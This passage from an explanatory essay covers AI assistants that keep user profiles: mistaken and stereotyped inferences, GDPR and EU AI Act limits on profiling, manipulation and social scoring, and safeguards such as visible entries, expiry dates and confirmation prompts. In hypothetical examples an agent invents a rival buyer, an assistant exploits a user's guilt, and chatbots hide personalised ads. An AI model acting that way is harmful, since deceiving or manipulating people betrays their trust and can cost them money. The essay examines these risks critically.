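The evidence for this warning is incomplete. *Tailored to you* describes a study in which giving an AI system access to previous chats made users see it more as a friend than as a tool. *Sensed but Not Told* reviews experiments with charity appeals in which an agent's emotional language and apparent personality changed trust and empathy, but did not consistently change donations. So, at least in short experiments, people who feel close to an assistant do not automatically obey it. Concealment is a separate problem. *LLM-Generated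 Ads* (2025) reports that people often fail to notice personalised advertisements in a chatbot's answers, and trust the chatbot less when it discloses them.

### Mistaken and stereotyped beliefs

A profile can also harm someone simply by being wrong. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) defines profiling as forming beliefs about an individual from generalisations about a group. Exosoul's first default profiles would have done this by labelling a new user an "opportunist" because their answers resembled those of certain students.

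The philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that a prejudiced belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. They reason that we owe apologies only to people we have wronged, and that someone who privately held a prejudiced belief about a friend would owe the friend an apology. Ma and Valton consider whether this applies to software, using the example of COMPAS, which estimates the risk that American defendants will reoffend. It gave a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours a score of 8, and a White man with two armed robberies a score of 3. One co-author thinks the score itself wronged her, while the other doesn't think it did if nobody had seen or used it.

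They agree that the evidence required for a belief should depend on what is at stake. A review of symptoms may be enough for a 75% probability of flu, but a 75% probability of cancer calls for further tests before anyone relies on it. Philosophers who think that only truth and evidence bear on belief would reject this, but they could still demand more evidence before acting. One train journey might justify showing Ruth the carbon charge, but not telling her employer that she is an environmentalist.

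Mistakes in a user's profile last longest when the user can't see them. Suppose Ruth declines a charge for nature projects on a booking because she distrusts the projects, and her assistant records that she doesn't care about nature. If it then hides such charges, she can't choose to pay for a better project, so every later booking seems to confirm the entry.

Google's developers have seen similar errors. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the example of a system that infers a love of heavy metal from concert tickets the user bought for a brother. It may also suggest an anniversary dinner after a divorce, or recommend a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. These mistakes are easy to recognise because they lead to odd suggestions. But a wrong entry about honesty might only make an assistant's advice slightly more suspicious, and the user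 would have no reason to look for the cause.

### What European law requires

Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which includes opinions about them. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as preferences, reliability or behaviour. An assistant that estimates a user's conscientiousness is therefore profiling them, whether it uses a questionnaire or their messages.

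Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. For a personal assistant, the most relevant exception is the user's explicit consent. Conscientiousness probably falls outside the protected categories. A purity score could reveal religious belief, and a relativism score is arguably a record of philosophical belief, though the regulation doesn't define that term.

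The EU's Court of Justice has applied Article 9 of the GDPR to indirect inference. In 2022 it ruled that publishing the name of a Lithuanian official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, and so counted as processing sensitive data. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that Article 9's prohibition applies regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. A developer therefore can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that its guess about a user's religion was wrong.

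| | Ruth answers a questionnaire | The assistant infers scores from her messages |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent for sensitive data | The first page can ask for it | The developer must ask separately, before the inference |
| Knowledge of what the profile contains | She has just supplied the answers | She depends on the developer to tell her |
| Right to see and correct the data | Yes | Yes, though she may not know that the scores exist |
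| Right to take the data to another service | Covers her answers | Probably does not cover the scores |

Google relies on consent as its legal basis for Gemini's Memory feature in the EU and the UK. A user's general consent to memory may not be explicit enough to cover an inference about religion that the user never expected.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, including those based on profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. A 20-euro charge is unlikely to be significant enough, but rejecting Victor's loan application because of his Machiavellianism score would be. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

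Article 5 of the EU's AI Act also bans certain uses of AI, including purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make a choice that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that exploited Ruth's guilt to get her to accept a 20-euro charge would probably fall outside this ban because the harm is too small. The ban might apply if Victor's agent invented a rival buyer and this caused Elena to lose thousands of euros.

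The Act also bans social scoring, which means evaluating people over time by their behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted" personality characteristics. The ban applies when the score leads to unjustified treatment or to worse treatment in an unrelated context. When Purcell and Bonnefon wrote their paper, the Commission was considering a ban on scoring by governments. The final version also covers companies, so a landlord could not safely reject Victor because of a score based on his chats about selling vans. A third ban covers using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. AI may still support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime.

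These three bans have applied since February 2025. The Act separately treats AI systems that profile job applicants as high-risk and subjects them to requirements such as human oversight. The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Comparing safeguards

The law leaves designers to decide how a profile should work from day to day. Storing it on the user's own device, as Exosoul's software shield could, makes it harder for a company to reuse the data for advertising. But if the assistant sends the profile to a model in a data centre with each request, much of that protection is lost. Dash and colleagues tried to protect users with software that rewords requests to hide sensitive information before they reach the assistant. More than 94% of the reworded requests no longer revealed that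 information, and they largely kept their meaning.

Storing data locally doesn't correct false entries, so the user has to be able to see them. Anthropic's list of topics suits this better than a summary that may omit details. Each entry should also show the messages it is based on, so that Ruth can tell whether "doesn't care about nature" came from something she wrote or from one declined charge. The choice blindness experiment suggests that people can overlook a wrong entry, so the assistant could ask Ruth for her own view before showing her what it has stored.

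Expiry dates remove entries that nobody checks. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but one period doesn't suit every entry in a profile. A travel date is useless within days, while a 60-year-old's trait scores may be informative for years. Expiry dates also don't account for sudden changes such as a divorce, so the assistant should ask again when it learns of one.

Asking users to confirm before a consequential action is the strongest protection against acting on a mistake, because they can object before the harm occurs. But confirming takes time, and people who have to approve every small choice will soon click "yes" without reading. An assistant should therefore save its questions for actions that are expensive, hard to undo or harmful to other people.

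Ruth can't confirm anything while she is asleep. If she can add the charge in the morning, the assistant could buy the fare without it before the fare expires. If the airline doesn't allow that, she could have set a limit in advance, such as 20 euros per flight, for the assistant to follow instead of guessing from her profile.
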